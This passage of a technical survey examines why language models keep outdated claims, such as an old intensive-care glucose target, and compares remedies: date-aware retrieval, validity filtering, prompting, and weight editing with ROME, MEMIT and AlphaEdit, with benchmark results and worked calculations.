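Outdated text can also dominate long after a correction because a model's stated cutoff describes only its newest material. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date that the model's knowledge of that source best matches. This date often differs greatly from the stated cutoff and varies between sources, so a model might be current on news but years behind on a medical specialty.

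Cheng and colleagues trace this to two causes. New collections of web pages contain a good deal of old text, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. If 40 hospitals each posted the 2004 sepsis guideline under their own letterhead, many of those copies could survive. This may be one reason Guan and colleagues saw accuracy decline gradually for newer guidelines instead of dropping at the cutoff. Users also can't easily look up the real cutoff dates. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that a model's release date gives only an upper limit, and that even this limit is less reliable for models that people can reach only through a company's servers.

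### Several routes to the same answer

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested models on 8,746 changes of office, such as one head of state replacing another. They looked for cases where a model gave the earlier office-holder the higher probability but switched to the later one when the question included a date. In four open models, this happened in 4% to 10% of the cases where the model could produce the newer name. In the three larger models, the rate peaked for changes in 2020 and 2021. That fits the frequency account, in which a model favors the claim that appeared more often in its training data, because little text about the new office-holders would have existed when developers collected that data.

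Hossain and colleagues then copied the activations at one layer from a run with a dated question into a run with an undated one. At the most effective layer, this changed the answer in 72% to 85% of cases, but 6 to 14 neighboring layers worked almost as well. The test shows where the answer can still be changed, which isn't necessarily where the model stores the fact.

Contradictions about real subjects are especially hard to locate inside a model. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained four models on contradictory statements and made a twin of each without the contradictions. They then copied activations from the twin's attention heads, the components that carry information between words, into the contradictory model. Copying 30 heads from several layers worked better than copying a whole layer, but still changed the answer for only 35% to 61% of contradictions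 about real subjects, compared with 68% to 98% for fictional people. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts, and that the answer comes from whichever circuit the question activates more strongly.

Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports a related result: her research group removed most of the neurons in the layers where earlier researchers had located factual knowledge, and the model's predictions hardly changed. None of these experiments used an overturned medical claim, but they give good reason to expect that blocking one route to the old answer will leave others open. That may be why an edit to the weights can hide a fact without removing it.

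Contradictory training text also makes answers unstable. Pham and colleagues compared twin models, only one of which was trained on contradictions. In both models, confidence in the answer rose through most of the layers. In the last few, it fell, but only in the model trained on contradictions.

As a result, users would see answers change from one attempt to the next. When Phan and Nguyen asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same 80 undated questions three times, all three answers fell into the same category for only 56% of the questions. In the blood-sugar example, software that picks each answer at random, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, would give three matching answers 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³). A tester who asks once may therefore get the new target and wrongly conclude that the model has dropped the old one.

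### Old answers without a date

In Guan and colleagues' test, models were much less accurate about older editions of guidelines than about current ones. This is a real difficulty for the frequency account, because models should describe past guidance well if old text is so plentiful. The balance of old and new text may differ from claim to claim. Most of the models in that test preferred the current recommendation, so newer text may have outnumbered older text for many of those guidelines, but nobody has counted, so this is only a guess.

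A better reply is that a model can learn a claim without learning its date. An article from 2004 would normally say that the target is 80 to 110, without adding "in 2004". Training on the article makes the range more probable without tying it to a year. A year in the footer comes too late to change this, because the model predicts each word only from the words before it.

Li and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. The model's activations separated reliable sources from unreliable ones when the source's name came at the start of each biography, but not when it came at the end. The model could also learn to use a label that works like a date. In one version, the volume number of a fictional newspaper showed which issues agreed with the other texts, and the model came to favor those issues.

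Models keep some record of when they learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small model on six sets of facts, one after another. A simple classifier could then use the model's activations to tell early facts from late ones with about 90% accuracy. But this record reflects the order of training, which is unrelated to when doctors believed the claim if the training text is shuffled.

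Larger models can use a date when someone supplies it. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording of the same legal passages and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever came second. Once each passage had a date and a label saying whether it was the original or the correction, those four chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. The labels made the task easy, but the result suggests that the models had mainly lacked information about which version was newer.

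Models can also recall the past well when the change was simple. Nine of the 11 models that Phan and Nguyen tested gave only the old Vietnamese province in 88% to 100% of their answers when the question included "as of January 2025". Everything written before the reform used the old map, and the change took effect on a single, widely reported day. Glucose targets changed over several years, at different times in different organizations. A model could therefore answer "80 to 110" because thousands of texts gave that range, but be unable to identify when it was standard because few of those texts included the dates. This makes asking a model what year its advice comes from a poor way to find out whether the advice is outdated.

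## Giving the model the current source when it answers

Developers can leave a model's weights unchanged and put the current document in its input with each question. Models usually follow a document they are given. Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models a one-line statement of the current advice on each of 87 medical reversals and told them to follow it. Every model gave the current answer at least 86 times. Making sure that the model receives the current document and not the outdated one is harder.

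Before anyone asks a question, a retrieval system splits a collection of documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects what the passage is about. When a question arrives, the system embeds it the same way and gives the language model the passages with the closest embeddings, perhaps five or ten.

Each step can fail. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's system for the glucose target in intensive care. Nobody may have added the current guideline to the collection. If it is there, the search may return a protocol from 2005 instead, or both. Even if the search returns only the current guideline, the model may answer with the old target of 80 to 110 mg/dL from its weights, or give the new range but leave out the threshold for starting insulin.

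### Why similarity can't identify the current rule

A common way to compare two embeddings is by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's embedding and d is the passage's. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

Suppose a shop's policy gives customers 30 days to return goods, and a later version gives them 60. The two passages differ by one number, so their embeddings are almost the same, and so are their similarities to the question "How long do I have to return a jacket?" The question mentions neither number, so any small difference in similarity has nothing to do with which rule is in force. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a change from 30 to 60 days to illustrate this problem. A better embedding model wouldn't fix it,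 because neither passage contains the fact that one rule replaced the other.

Naming the version in the question does little to help the search find the right page. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library, when the setting first appeared in version 2.1. The search ranked the 2.0 page last among seven versions, because most of the later pages described the setting and the "2.0" in the question had little effect on the ranking.

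A search sometimes misses the document that overturns a claim because its wording is too different from the original's. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes a case in which someone asks a system whether a drug's approval is still valid. The search finds the approval, which closely matches the question, but misses the recall notice, which uses other words. Retraction notices are probably hard to find for the same reason, since a notice may discuss data and audits without repeating the paper's medical claim.

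### Searching within the right version

*VersionRAG* records which document and version each passage comes from. A language model identifies which version a question concerns, and the system then searches only passages from that version. The system also compares consecutive versions in advance and stores a description of each change.

Stuhlmann and colleagues tested this on 869 questions about 882 versions of software documents and 547 questions about 355 versions of five British laws. The table gives the range of accuracy across four language models.

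| System | Software documents | British laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 34.3–57.6% | 20.7–26.0% |
| Version-aware search, no change records | 78.8–87.4% | 64.5–70.4% |
| Version-aware search with change records | 84.2–94.4% | 67.6–74.8% |

These figures come from the revised paper. People still quote the first version's result of 90% against 58% for plain retrieval, as *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings* does.

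The full system stores versions and changes in a graph database, but a hospital could get most of the benefit without one. On the software questions, with one of the four models, a simple filter on version labels scored 85.5% and the graph without change records scored 86.1%. That difference could easily be due to chance.

The change records matter most for questions such as "When was this feature added?", which often can't be answered from any single document. Removing the records lowered the same model's accuracy on such questions from 86% to 59%. Asking when the glucose target changed is a similar question, unless an article describes the change.

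Archives often have gaps, so Stuhlmann and colleagues also deleted intermediate versions and repeated 107 of these questions. With 26% of the versions left, the system named the exact version in 19.6% of cases, down from 82.2%. But in 85.0% of cases it correctly placed the change between two remaining versions, so its answers became vaguer without becoming less reliable.

The gains would be smaller in everyday use, because four of the six kinds of question in the test were designed to depend on versions. A nurse who asks for a glucose target also won't name an edition, so the software needs a default, normally the edition in force today. It also needs a way to match a phrase like "in 2005" to the edition in force then.

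### When old and current passages arrive together

If the search returns both the current and the outdated version, the model has to choose between them. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how well models do this in *HoH*, using questions built from changes between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The full set has 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer, and they tested models on 10,000 of them. In the prompt, they gave the current date and the date each passage was last modified, and told the model to prioritize the most current information.

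The next table compares answers with and without one outdated passage. In both cases the model also received one current passage and two irrelevant ones. The remaining answers expressed uncertainty.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
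| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

Irrelevant passages did much less harm. Increasing them from two to six lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by less than half a point, whereas the single outdated passage lowered it by 12 points.

The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the better order differed between models. Llama-3.1-70B answered 88.0% of questions correctly with the newest passage first and 74.4% with the oldest first. Qwen2.5-7B did better with the oldest first, answering 61.7% correctly compared with 40.8% with the newest first. A developer would have to test the order for each new model.

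Ouyang and colleagues found that the greatest danger came when the search returned an outdated passage and no current one, because the models then often gave confident wrong answers. When the search returned neither, they were more likely to admit that they didn't know. If a collection lacks the current document, it is therefore safer without the outdated one.

These models date from 2024, and the outdated passages were earlier versions of the same articles, so the old and new passages were more alike than old and new sources on the web usually are. Even so, Zeng and colleagues note that search tools were of limited help in tests by Guan and colleagues, which included newer models.

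Models find it even harder to choose the right document when the documents have no dates. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) tested models on 568 questions from the DRBench benchmark. The questions were about invented company facts, so models could not answer from memory. Each question came with one correct document and several outdated, false or irrelevant ones. With five documents, three models of 2 to 14 billion parameters answered 11% to 18% of questions correctly. A method that gives more weight to documents that seem to contain an answer raised this to between 17% and 21%.

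The outdated documents in that test read as authoritative and up to date, and the models did not receive the recorded dates, so a careful person might have done badly too. The low scores are more a reason to supply the dates than a measure of how well the models reason.

### How an outdated document overturns a correct answer

A model can do worse with an outdated document than with no document. Ahmed and colleagues measured this with 317 reversals (87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies). They first asked each question without a document and kept those that the model answered correctly. Then they asked those questions again with a one-line statement of the old advice and its year.

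When the prompt included the old advice under a neutral heading with no further instruction, Llama-3.1-8B changed 30% of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5-7B changed 37%. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, those shares rose to 66% and 75%. A developer might add that instruction to stop a model from using old knowledge. It works well while the document collection is current, but it makes every outdated document more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

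Larger models were no safer. With the instruction, the old advice overturned 85% of Qwen2.5-72B's correct medical answers and 91% of Llama-3.1-70B's. For GPT-5.5, the newest model tested, it overturned 74 of 83 correct answers in medicine, but only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The software and platform policy samples are too small for a reliable rate.

Ahmed and colleagues counted unclear replies as overturned answers, but where they separated the two, more than 90% of the failures repeated the old advice. A more serious limitation is that each "document" was a single sentence. A real guideline from 2004 would contain other signs of its age, such as references that stop in 2003, and a capable model might detect them.

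Asking the model to judge whether a document is outdated is not a reliable safeguard. Given the date of each medical statement and the current date, Llama-3.1-8B labeled all 87 outdated statements as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B called 76 of the outdated statements uncertain and identified only one as superseded. Models also followed outdated statements they had flagged as superseded in a separate prompt. Given these statements, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without a document.

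### Dates and end dates

Giving a document's date is less useful than saying when its advice stopped applying. For 50 reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old evidence twice, giving the current date as before the advice changed in one case and after it changed in the other. A model that used the dates properly would give the old answer for the earlier date and the new answer for the later one. The table shows how many of the 50 pairs each large model got right.

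| Information supplied | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Dates only | 6 | 7 |
| End of validity, stated in a sentence | 50 | 47 |
| End of validity, stated in a small table | 50 | 50 |

An end date makes the task easy because the model only has to compare two dates. With only publication dates, the model has to know or guess when the advice changed. Two smaller models improved much less when given the end date, so a hospital using a small model should let ordinary software compare the dates.

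Many systems try to solve the problem by favoring newer documents. Ahmed and colleagues tested a rule that ranks passages by this score:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Replacement is 1 if the passage contains wording about one rule superseding another, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a 2005 protocol has a similarity of 0.82 to the question and a 2024 guideline has 0.80. If these are the oldest and newest documents and neither contains such wording, the protocol scores 0.41 and the guideline 0.90. If someone has swapped the dates by mistake, the protocol scores 0.91 and ranks well above the guideline.

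Each question in the test had one current document and two outdated ones. With accurate dates, the rule lowered the failure rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, but the rate was still 53% to 61%. Without dates, the rule made little difference. With wrong dates, it never ranked the current document first.

Favoring new documents can also push current ones out of the top results. Ouyang and colleagues built a search engine that lowers a document's rank as it ages. The share of questions with an outdated document among the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current document also fell, from 87% to 70%. Age is a poor substitute for a record of which advice is valid, because a guideline from 2019 may still be in force and a blog post from last week may repeat a claim that trials overturned in 2009.

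### When a model keeps to its memory

Early research on context-memory conflict suggested that models often ignore a document that contradicts what they learned in training. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one and asked a question that the passage answered. Across seven models, they still got the answer from training about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues instead used fluent passages written to support a different answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time.

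Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to coherence. A passage about a film director still describes that director's career after someone swaps the name, so its details point to the original answer. A passage written from scratch has no such clues. This is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not test it directly, and the two studies also used different models.

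Jeripity Venkata tested the effects of confidence and the task in new experiments with 450 questions, mostly about creative works. Each model saw one sentence stating a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film. The table shows how often models followed that sentence. The last column comes from a set of 100 questions.

| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Sentence shown after the model had answered | Model told to use its own knowledge |
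|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

Once a model had given its own answer, whether it followed the wrong sentence depended partly on how well known the subject was. GPT-5.5 followed it for 95% of the most obscure subjects but only 71% of the best known. If the same is true of medical claims, a widely repeated one such as the old glucose target would be among the harder ones to displace. A user who sees a stale answer should start a new conversation with the current document instead of pasting it below the old answer.

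When the prompt told the five models to use only the document, they did so almost every time. Other tests suggest that models are less reliable with longer documents. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave six models whole passages that agreed or disagreed with what the models had learned. The models could easily copy a sentence from either kind of passage. They had more trouble answering a question from the passage alone when it contradicted their knowledge, even though the instructions said to ignore that knowledge. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible contradictory passages than with passages that matched its knowledge.

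Those passages included absurd claims, such as that a dance party made grooves on a moon of Mars, so the drop would probably be smaller for a real guideline. Sun and colleagues also found that repeating the passage several times improved accuracy when the model was supposed to rely on it. The improvement was about as large as, or larger than, the one from adding a written explanation of the contradiction.

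The opposite error was just as common. When the instructions told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge, a plausible contradictory passage reduced its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that a model may keep outdated knowledge despite a good document or defer too much to a flawed one. Instructions that reduce one of these risks tend to increase the other.

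Engineers have also tried to settle these conflicts inside the model by adjusting attention heads that seem to make it rely on either its memory or the document. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), such heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not steer the model reliably. For now, controlling which documents reach the model is safer.

### Following new guidance only in part

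A model can accept that guidance has changed and still get the new recommendation partly wrong. Zeng and colleagues measured this with ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 changes to individual medical recommendations. To build it, they started with 3,411 chains of guidelines assembled by Guan and colleagues and kept pairs of consecutive editions for which both full texts were available. GPT-5 extracted 1,849 possible changes from these pairs and rejected 140 of them in a separate check.

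The changes fall into 12 types, including new doses, new thresholds and the replacement of one treatment by another. The largest type, with 541 cases, is a new recommendation absent from the old edition. Nearly a third of the set therefore tests whether a model can take in new advice when there is no old claim to drop.

In the main test, each of 14 models received the topic, the old recommendation with its year, and supporting evidence from the new guideline with its year. The model then had to write the updated recommendation. (In two other conditions, Zeng and colleagues withheld the new evidence or all the guidance.) GPT-5 graded the answers on three points:

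- Recognition means that the answer reflects the direction or meaning of the change.
- Clinical correctness means that it is consistent with the current recommendation.
- Full incorporation means that it includes every clinically important part of the change.

For the glucose reversal, an answer of "aim for 140 to 180 mg/dL" would show recognition. If the new guideline also said to start insulin at 180, an answer that left this out would not count as full incorporation.

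| Model | Recognition | Clinically correct | Full incorporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the best of the 14 models, but its answers still missed some important part of the change in 22% of cases. Larger models did better overall, but within a model family, the gap between recognizing a change and fully incorporating it hardly narrowed with size. It was 32.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 30.8 for Qwen3-32B. MedGemma's medical training didn't close the gap either.

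Qwen3-4B failed to incorporate the change fully in 41.5% of cases, but it kept clinically meaningful outdated content in only 5.9%. More often, it left something out, such as a condition on who should receive the treatment, or got the strength of the recommendation wrong. The prompt asked for a concise recommendation, which may have encouraged omissions. The odds of full incorporation roughly halved with each standard deviation increase in the recommendation's length.

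Omissions can still be dangerous. Two surgeons, one orthopedic and one cardiac, graded 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers. They judged 144 incomplete and considered 61 of those clinically incorrect. The sample overrepresented some types of change, so the share could differ in the full set.

Qwen3-4B did worst on replacements, recognizing 94.5% of them but fully incorporating only 41.1%. It fully incorporated 72.0% of removals, where the new edition withdraws the old advice without replacing it. There were only 73 replacements, and the overall variation among the 12 types could be due to chance (P = 0.068), but the difference between replacements and removals remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One possible reason for the difference is that a replacement may come with its own doses, conditions and exceptions, which give the model more to get wrong.

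Outdated content persisted most often when a guideline changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation. Qwen3-4B retained outdated content in 10.7% of these cases, compared with 3.0% of cases where the guideline added content. A change from "give this drug" to "consider this drug" alters few words, and a model can easily lose it when rewriting the advice.

Zeng and colleagues then told Qwen3-4B explicitly to put the updated evidence ahead of conflicting older guidance.

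| Outcome | Standard prompt | Prompt stressing the new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps outdated content | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Mixes old and new advice | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Clinically correct | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Full incorporation | 58.5% | 59.3% |

The first three improvements are statistically reliable, but the last could be due to chance. The instruction therefore helped with the old advice it addressed but did little about missing details. It takes so little effort to add that it is still worth using, though larger models may respond differently.

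GPT-5 built the test and graded it, which could have favored certain kinds of answer. When GPT-5.6 Sol regraded Qwen3-4B's answers, the gap between recognition and full incorporation shrank only from 32.3 to 31.4 points. The surgeons were stricter than GPT-5, finding full incorporation in 52.0% of their sample, against GPT-5's 57.3%. ChronoEvo also gave every model the right evidence, so its results leave out the search errors that a system in real use would make.

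### A procedure for supplying the current source

The first step is to find the superseded documents in the collection. *GVD* (2026) describes a way to automate much of this by grouping documents into families of versions and comparing each new rule with the earlier rules in its family. If no earlier rule has a similarity of at least 0.85, the software stores the new one as an addition. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the new rule agrees or conflicts with the similar earlier one. Someone with medical knowledge should review the conflicts before anything is removed from the search.

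A hospital can move old documents to an archive that ordinary questions don't reach, rather than delete them, so that the system can still answer a lawyer's question about care in 2005. It can also label every passage, since software may separate a passage from its title page. A label for an old insulin protocol might read: "In force from March 2005 to June 2010. Replaced by the protocol of July 2010." In Ahmed and colleagues' test, stating explicitly when a source stopped being valid worked far better than giving its publication date.

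The next step is to filter by validity before ranking by similarity. For a question about date t, the search should consider only passages for which:

valid from ≤ t < valid until

For most questions t is today, and for the lawyer's question it is the date of the death. Unlike a preference for newer documents, this rule keeps an old guideline that is still in force. Its weakness is that review articles and lecture slides have no official end date. Whoever maintains the collection has to either leave them out or link them to the guideline they rely on, so that they expire with it.

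Some outdated passages will get through because of missing or wrong dates, so it is worth checking the search results for contradictions. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes a check that needs no language model. It first measures whether two passages concern the same subject:

overlap(x, y) = |W(x) ∩ W(y)| / min(|W(x)|, |W(y)|)

W(x) is the set of meaningful words in passage x. If a short current rule has six such words, a long old one has 40, and they share five, the overlap is 5/6, or 83%. Dividing by all 41 different words would give 12% and miss the match. The check then looks for signs of disagreement, such as opposite words or sets of numbers with none in common. It would flag 80 to 110 against 140 to 180, but its number test would miss 140 to 180 against 140 to 200 because both contain 140. When dates can't settle a conflict, the software keeps both passages and reports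 it.

The prompt should then give the current text and state what changed. The hospital's prompt could say: "The target for most adults in intensive care is now 140 to 180 mg/dL, with insulin starting at about 180. It replaces the earlier target of 80 to 110." The change records in *VersionRAG* improved answers to questions about changes, and a sentence like this also prepares the model for a user who assumes the old target. The prompt should tell the model to prefer the supplied text only if the filter is reliable, because the same instruction did so much harm when the documents were outdated.

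Finally, a person or a program has to compare the answer with the new text part by part. For the glucose guideline, the parts are the patients it covers, the threshold for starting insulin, the target range and the exceptions. Asking only "Does this answer follow the new guideline?" could miss the kind of incomplete answer that was common in ChronoEvo.

A second language model can do this checking, but its own memory may interfere. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether 50 answers matched a reference answer. Its agreement with a human grader was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while two humans reached 0.90. In one case GPT-4o rejected an answer because its advice was dangerous, even though it matched the reference. A checker that had learned the old glucose target could reject a correct answer in the same way. Such mistakes would be easier to spot if the checker had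 to quote the guideline sentence that supports each part of its verdict.

If no valid document survives the filter, the software should tell the user so instead of letting the model answer from its weights.

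## Editing the stored fact in the model's weights

Developers can try to change the fact inside the model instead of supplying a document with every question. Knowledge editing does this with a small, calculated change to the weights, which takes far less computing than retraining. The best-known methods usually change the answer to a direct question. But researchers have recovered most of the old answers afterwards, and other facts that depend on the edited one often don't change.

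### Finding the layer

The main methods treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In "The Space Needle is in Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is "is in the city of", and the object is Seattle. An edit replaces the object and keeps the subject and relation.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the part of a model that supplies the object. They ran the model three times on the same unfinished sentence. In the first run, they saved the model's normal activations. In the second, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, which made the right answer less probable. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one saved activation and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

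Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, which processes each word separately. Restoring the feed-forward block's output at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

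Meng and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers store facts about a subject, but this is still disputed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between the results of tracing a fact and those of editing it, and models seem to hold many facts in more than one place.

### The ROME update

The method that Meng and colleagues built on this idea is called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats one matrix in the feed-forward block, W, as a table. The matrix receives a list of numbers called a key, which represents the subject, and multiplies it to produce another list called a value, which represents what the model retrieves about that subject. An edit has three steps:

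1. Compute the key k\*. The software records the input to W at the end of the subject's name and averages it over about 50 short random openings, so that the key doesn't depend on one sentence.
2. Find the new value v\*. The software searches for an output that would make the model give the new object, while hardly changing how it completes "[subject] is a".
3. Change W so that it turns k\* into v\* while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

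The last step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C, estimated from Wikipedia, measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys. The factor C⁻¹ shifts the change away from the most heavily used directions. The numerator of Λ is the gap between the value the model should retrieve and the one it retrieves now.

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues wrote CounterFact, a set of 21,919 deliberately false facts. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new object was more probable than the old one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old object, the old object was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. These scores only compare two answers, so an edit can pass even when the model would reply with something else.

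### A worked example

Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each. In real models they have thousands, and no single number stands for a blood-sugar target. The key for "adults in intensive care" is (1, 1), and the key for "adults on ordinary wards" is (1, 0). Before the edit, W returns every key unchanged, so the intensive care key produces the value (1, 1). Suppose that value leads to the answer "80 to 110", and (1, 3) leads to "140 to 180". The edit must then add (0, 2) to the value that the intensive care key produces.

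Suppose also that ordinary text uses the first direction four times as heavily as the second, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The calculation is then:

- C⁻¹k\* = (1/4, 1/1) = (0.25, 1)
- (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* = 0.25 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.25
- Λ = (0, 2) / 1.25 = (0, 1.6)

Multiplying Λ by (0.25, 1) gives a change with rows (0, 0) and (0.4, 1.6). The new matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6). It turns the intensive care key (1, 1) into (1, 3), as intended. But it also turns the ward key into (1, 0.4) instead of (1, 0), so an edit about one group of patients has slightly altered what the model retrieves about another. Without C, the smallest change would have moved the ward value further, to (1, 1).

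### Editing many facts with MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME changes one fact at a time, and repeating it causes damage. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore developed MEMIT, which solves for many facts together:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the change to W. The columns of K₁ are the keys of all the facts to edit, and those of R are the gaps between their desired and present values. C₀ corresponds to C, multiplied by a factor that sets how strongly to protect existing knowledge. ROME makes the new value exact, whereas MEMIT balances fitting the new facts against preserving the old ones. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, using six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The first layer closes a sixth of the gap, the second a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest.

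Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 real facts into GPT-J at once. The model then gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they inserted the same facts one after another with ROME, the model gave the new answer only 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

A hospital would not receive all its corrections at once, however, and repeated rounds of editing can harm a model even with MEMIT. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to prevent this by allowing changes only in directions that the protected facts don't use. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and compute a projection P that removes any part of a change that would affect them:

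(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The full update is:

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits so that later edits don't undo them, and the identity matrix I keeps the change small. In the worked example, protecting the ward key (1, 0) leaves only the second direction free. The table shows how each method would handle the intensive care edit.

| Method | Value for intensive care (goal: (1, 3)) | Unwanted change to the ward value |
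|---|---|---|
| Smallest change, ignoring other keys | (1, 3) | 1.00 |
| ROME | (1, 3) | 0.40 |
| MEMIT | (1, 2.11) | 0.22 |
| AlphaEdit, with the ward key protected | (1, 2) | 0 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit fall short of the goal here because their formulas also limit the change. With realistic settings, the shortfall can be much smaller. AlphaEdit works only if some directions are unused. If the protected facts used both, P would be zero and no edit would be possible. Real keys use nearly every direction a little, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free when its use falls below a small threshold. Their guarantee is therefore approximate and covers only facts that the Wikipedia sample represents. A hospital would have to check whether the sample represents glucose targets on ordinary wards.

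### What the blood-sugar reversal loses as a triple

The current claim about blood sugar doesn't fit into one triple. The table lists the triples an editor would need for the claim's main parts, along with some neighboring facts that the edit must not change.

| Subject | Relation | Object | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in intensive care | Glucose target | 140–180 mg/dL | Insert |
| Adults in intensive care | Glucose level for starting insulin | About 180 mg/dL | Insert |
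| Selected cardiac surgery patients | Glucose target | 110–140 mg/dL | Protect |
| Adults in hospital outside intensive care | Glucose target | 100–180 mg/dL | Protect |
| Adults in intensive care in 2005 | Glucose target | 80–110 mg/dL | Protect |

Editing only the first row leaves the old insulin threshold in place, so the model could state the new target and still propose insulin at 125 mg/dL. Even all five rows leave out the words "for most patients", the condition that glucose must not drop too low, and the reason for the change. An editor also could not enter both 140–180 and the equally current 140–200, because MEMIT allows only one object for each subject and relation in a set of edits. Every exception needs its own subject, and those subjects share so many words that their keys may be close together, like the two keys in the worked example.

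ROME also depends on the subject's name, because it changes what the model retrieves when it reaches the end of a phrase such as "adults in intensive care". A patient's chart may describe a 70-year-old on a ventilator without using that phrase or a similar one, and the edit might then have no effect. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in one direction, so a question that starts from the range and asks which patients it applies to would need a separate edit. They also note that they had not investigated numerical knowledge, which is most of what changed in this reversal.

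### Ripple effects

A new fact usually has consequences for other facts. If a footballer changes teams, the league he plays in and the country he lives in may change as well. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these consequences ripple effects and use six kinds of test for them. The table illustrates each test with their example of giving the musician Prince a new sibling, and the last column adapts it to blood sugar.

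| What the test checks | Prince's new sibling | Blood-sugar counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | The sibling's sibling is Prince | A target of 80 to 110 is too low for these patients |
| Facts about the new object | The profession of Prince's sibling | The new target in mmol/L |
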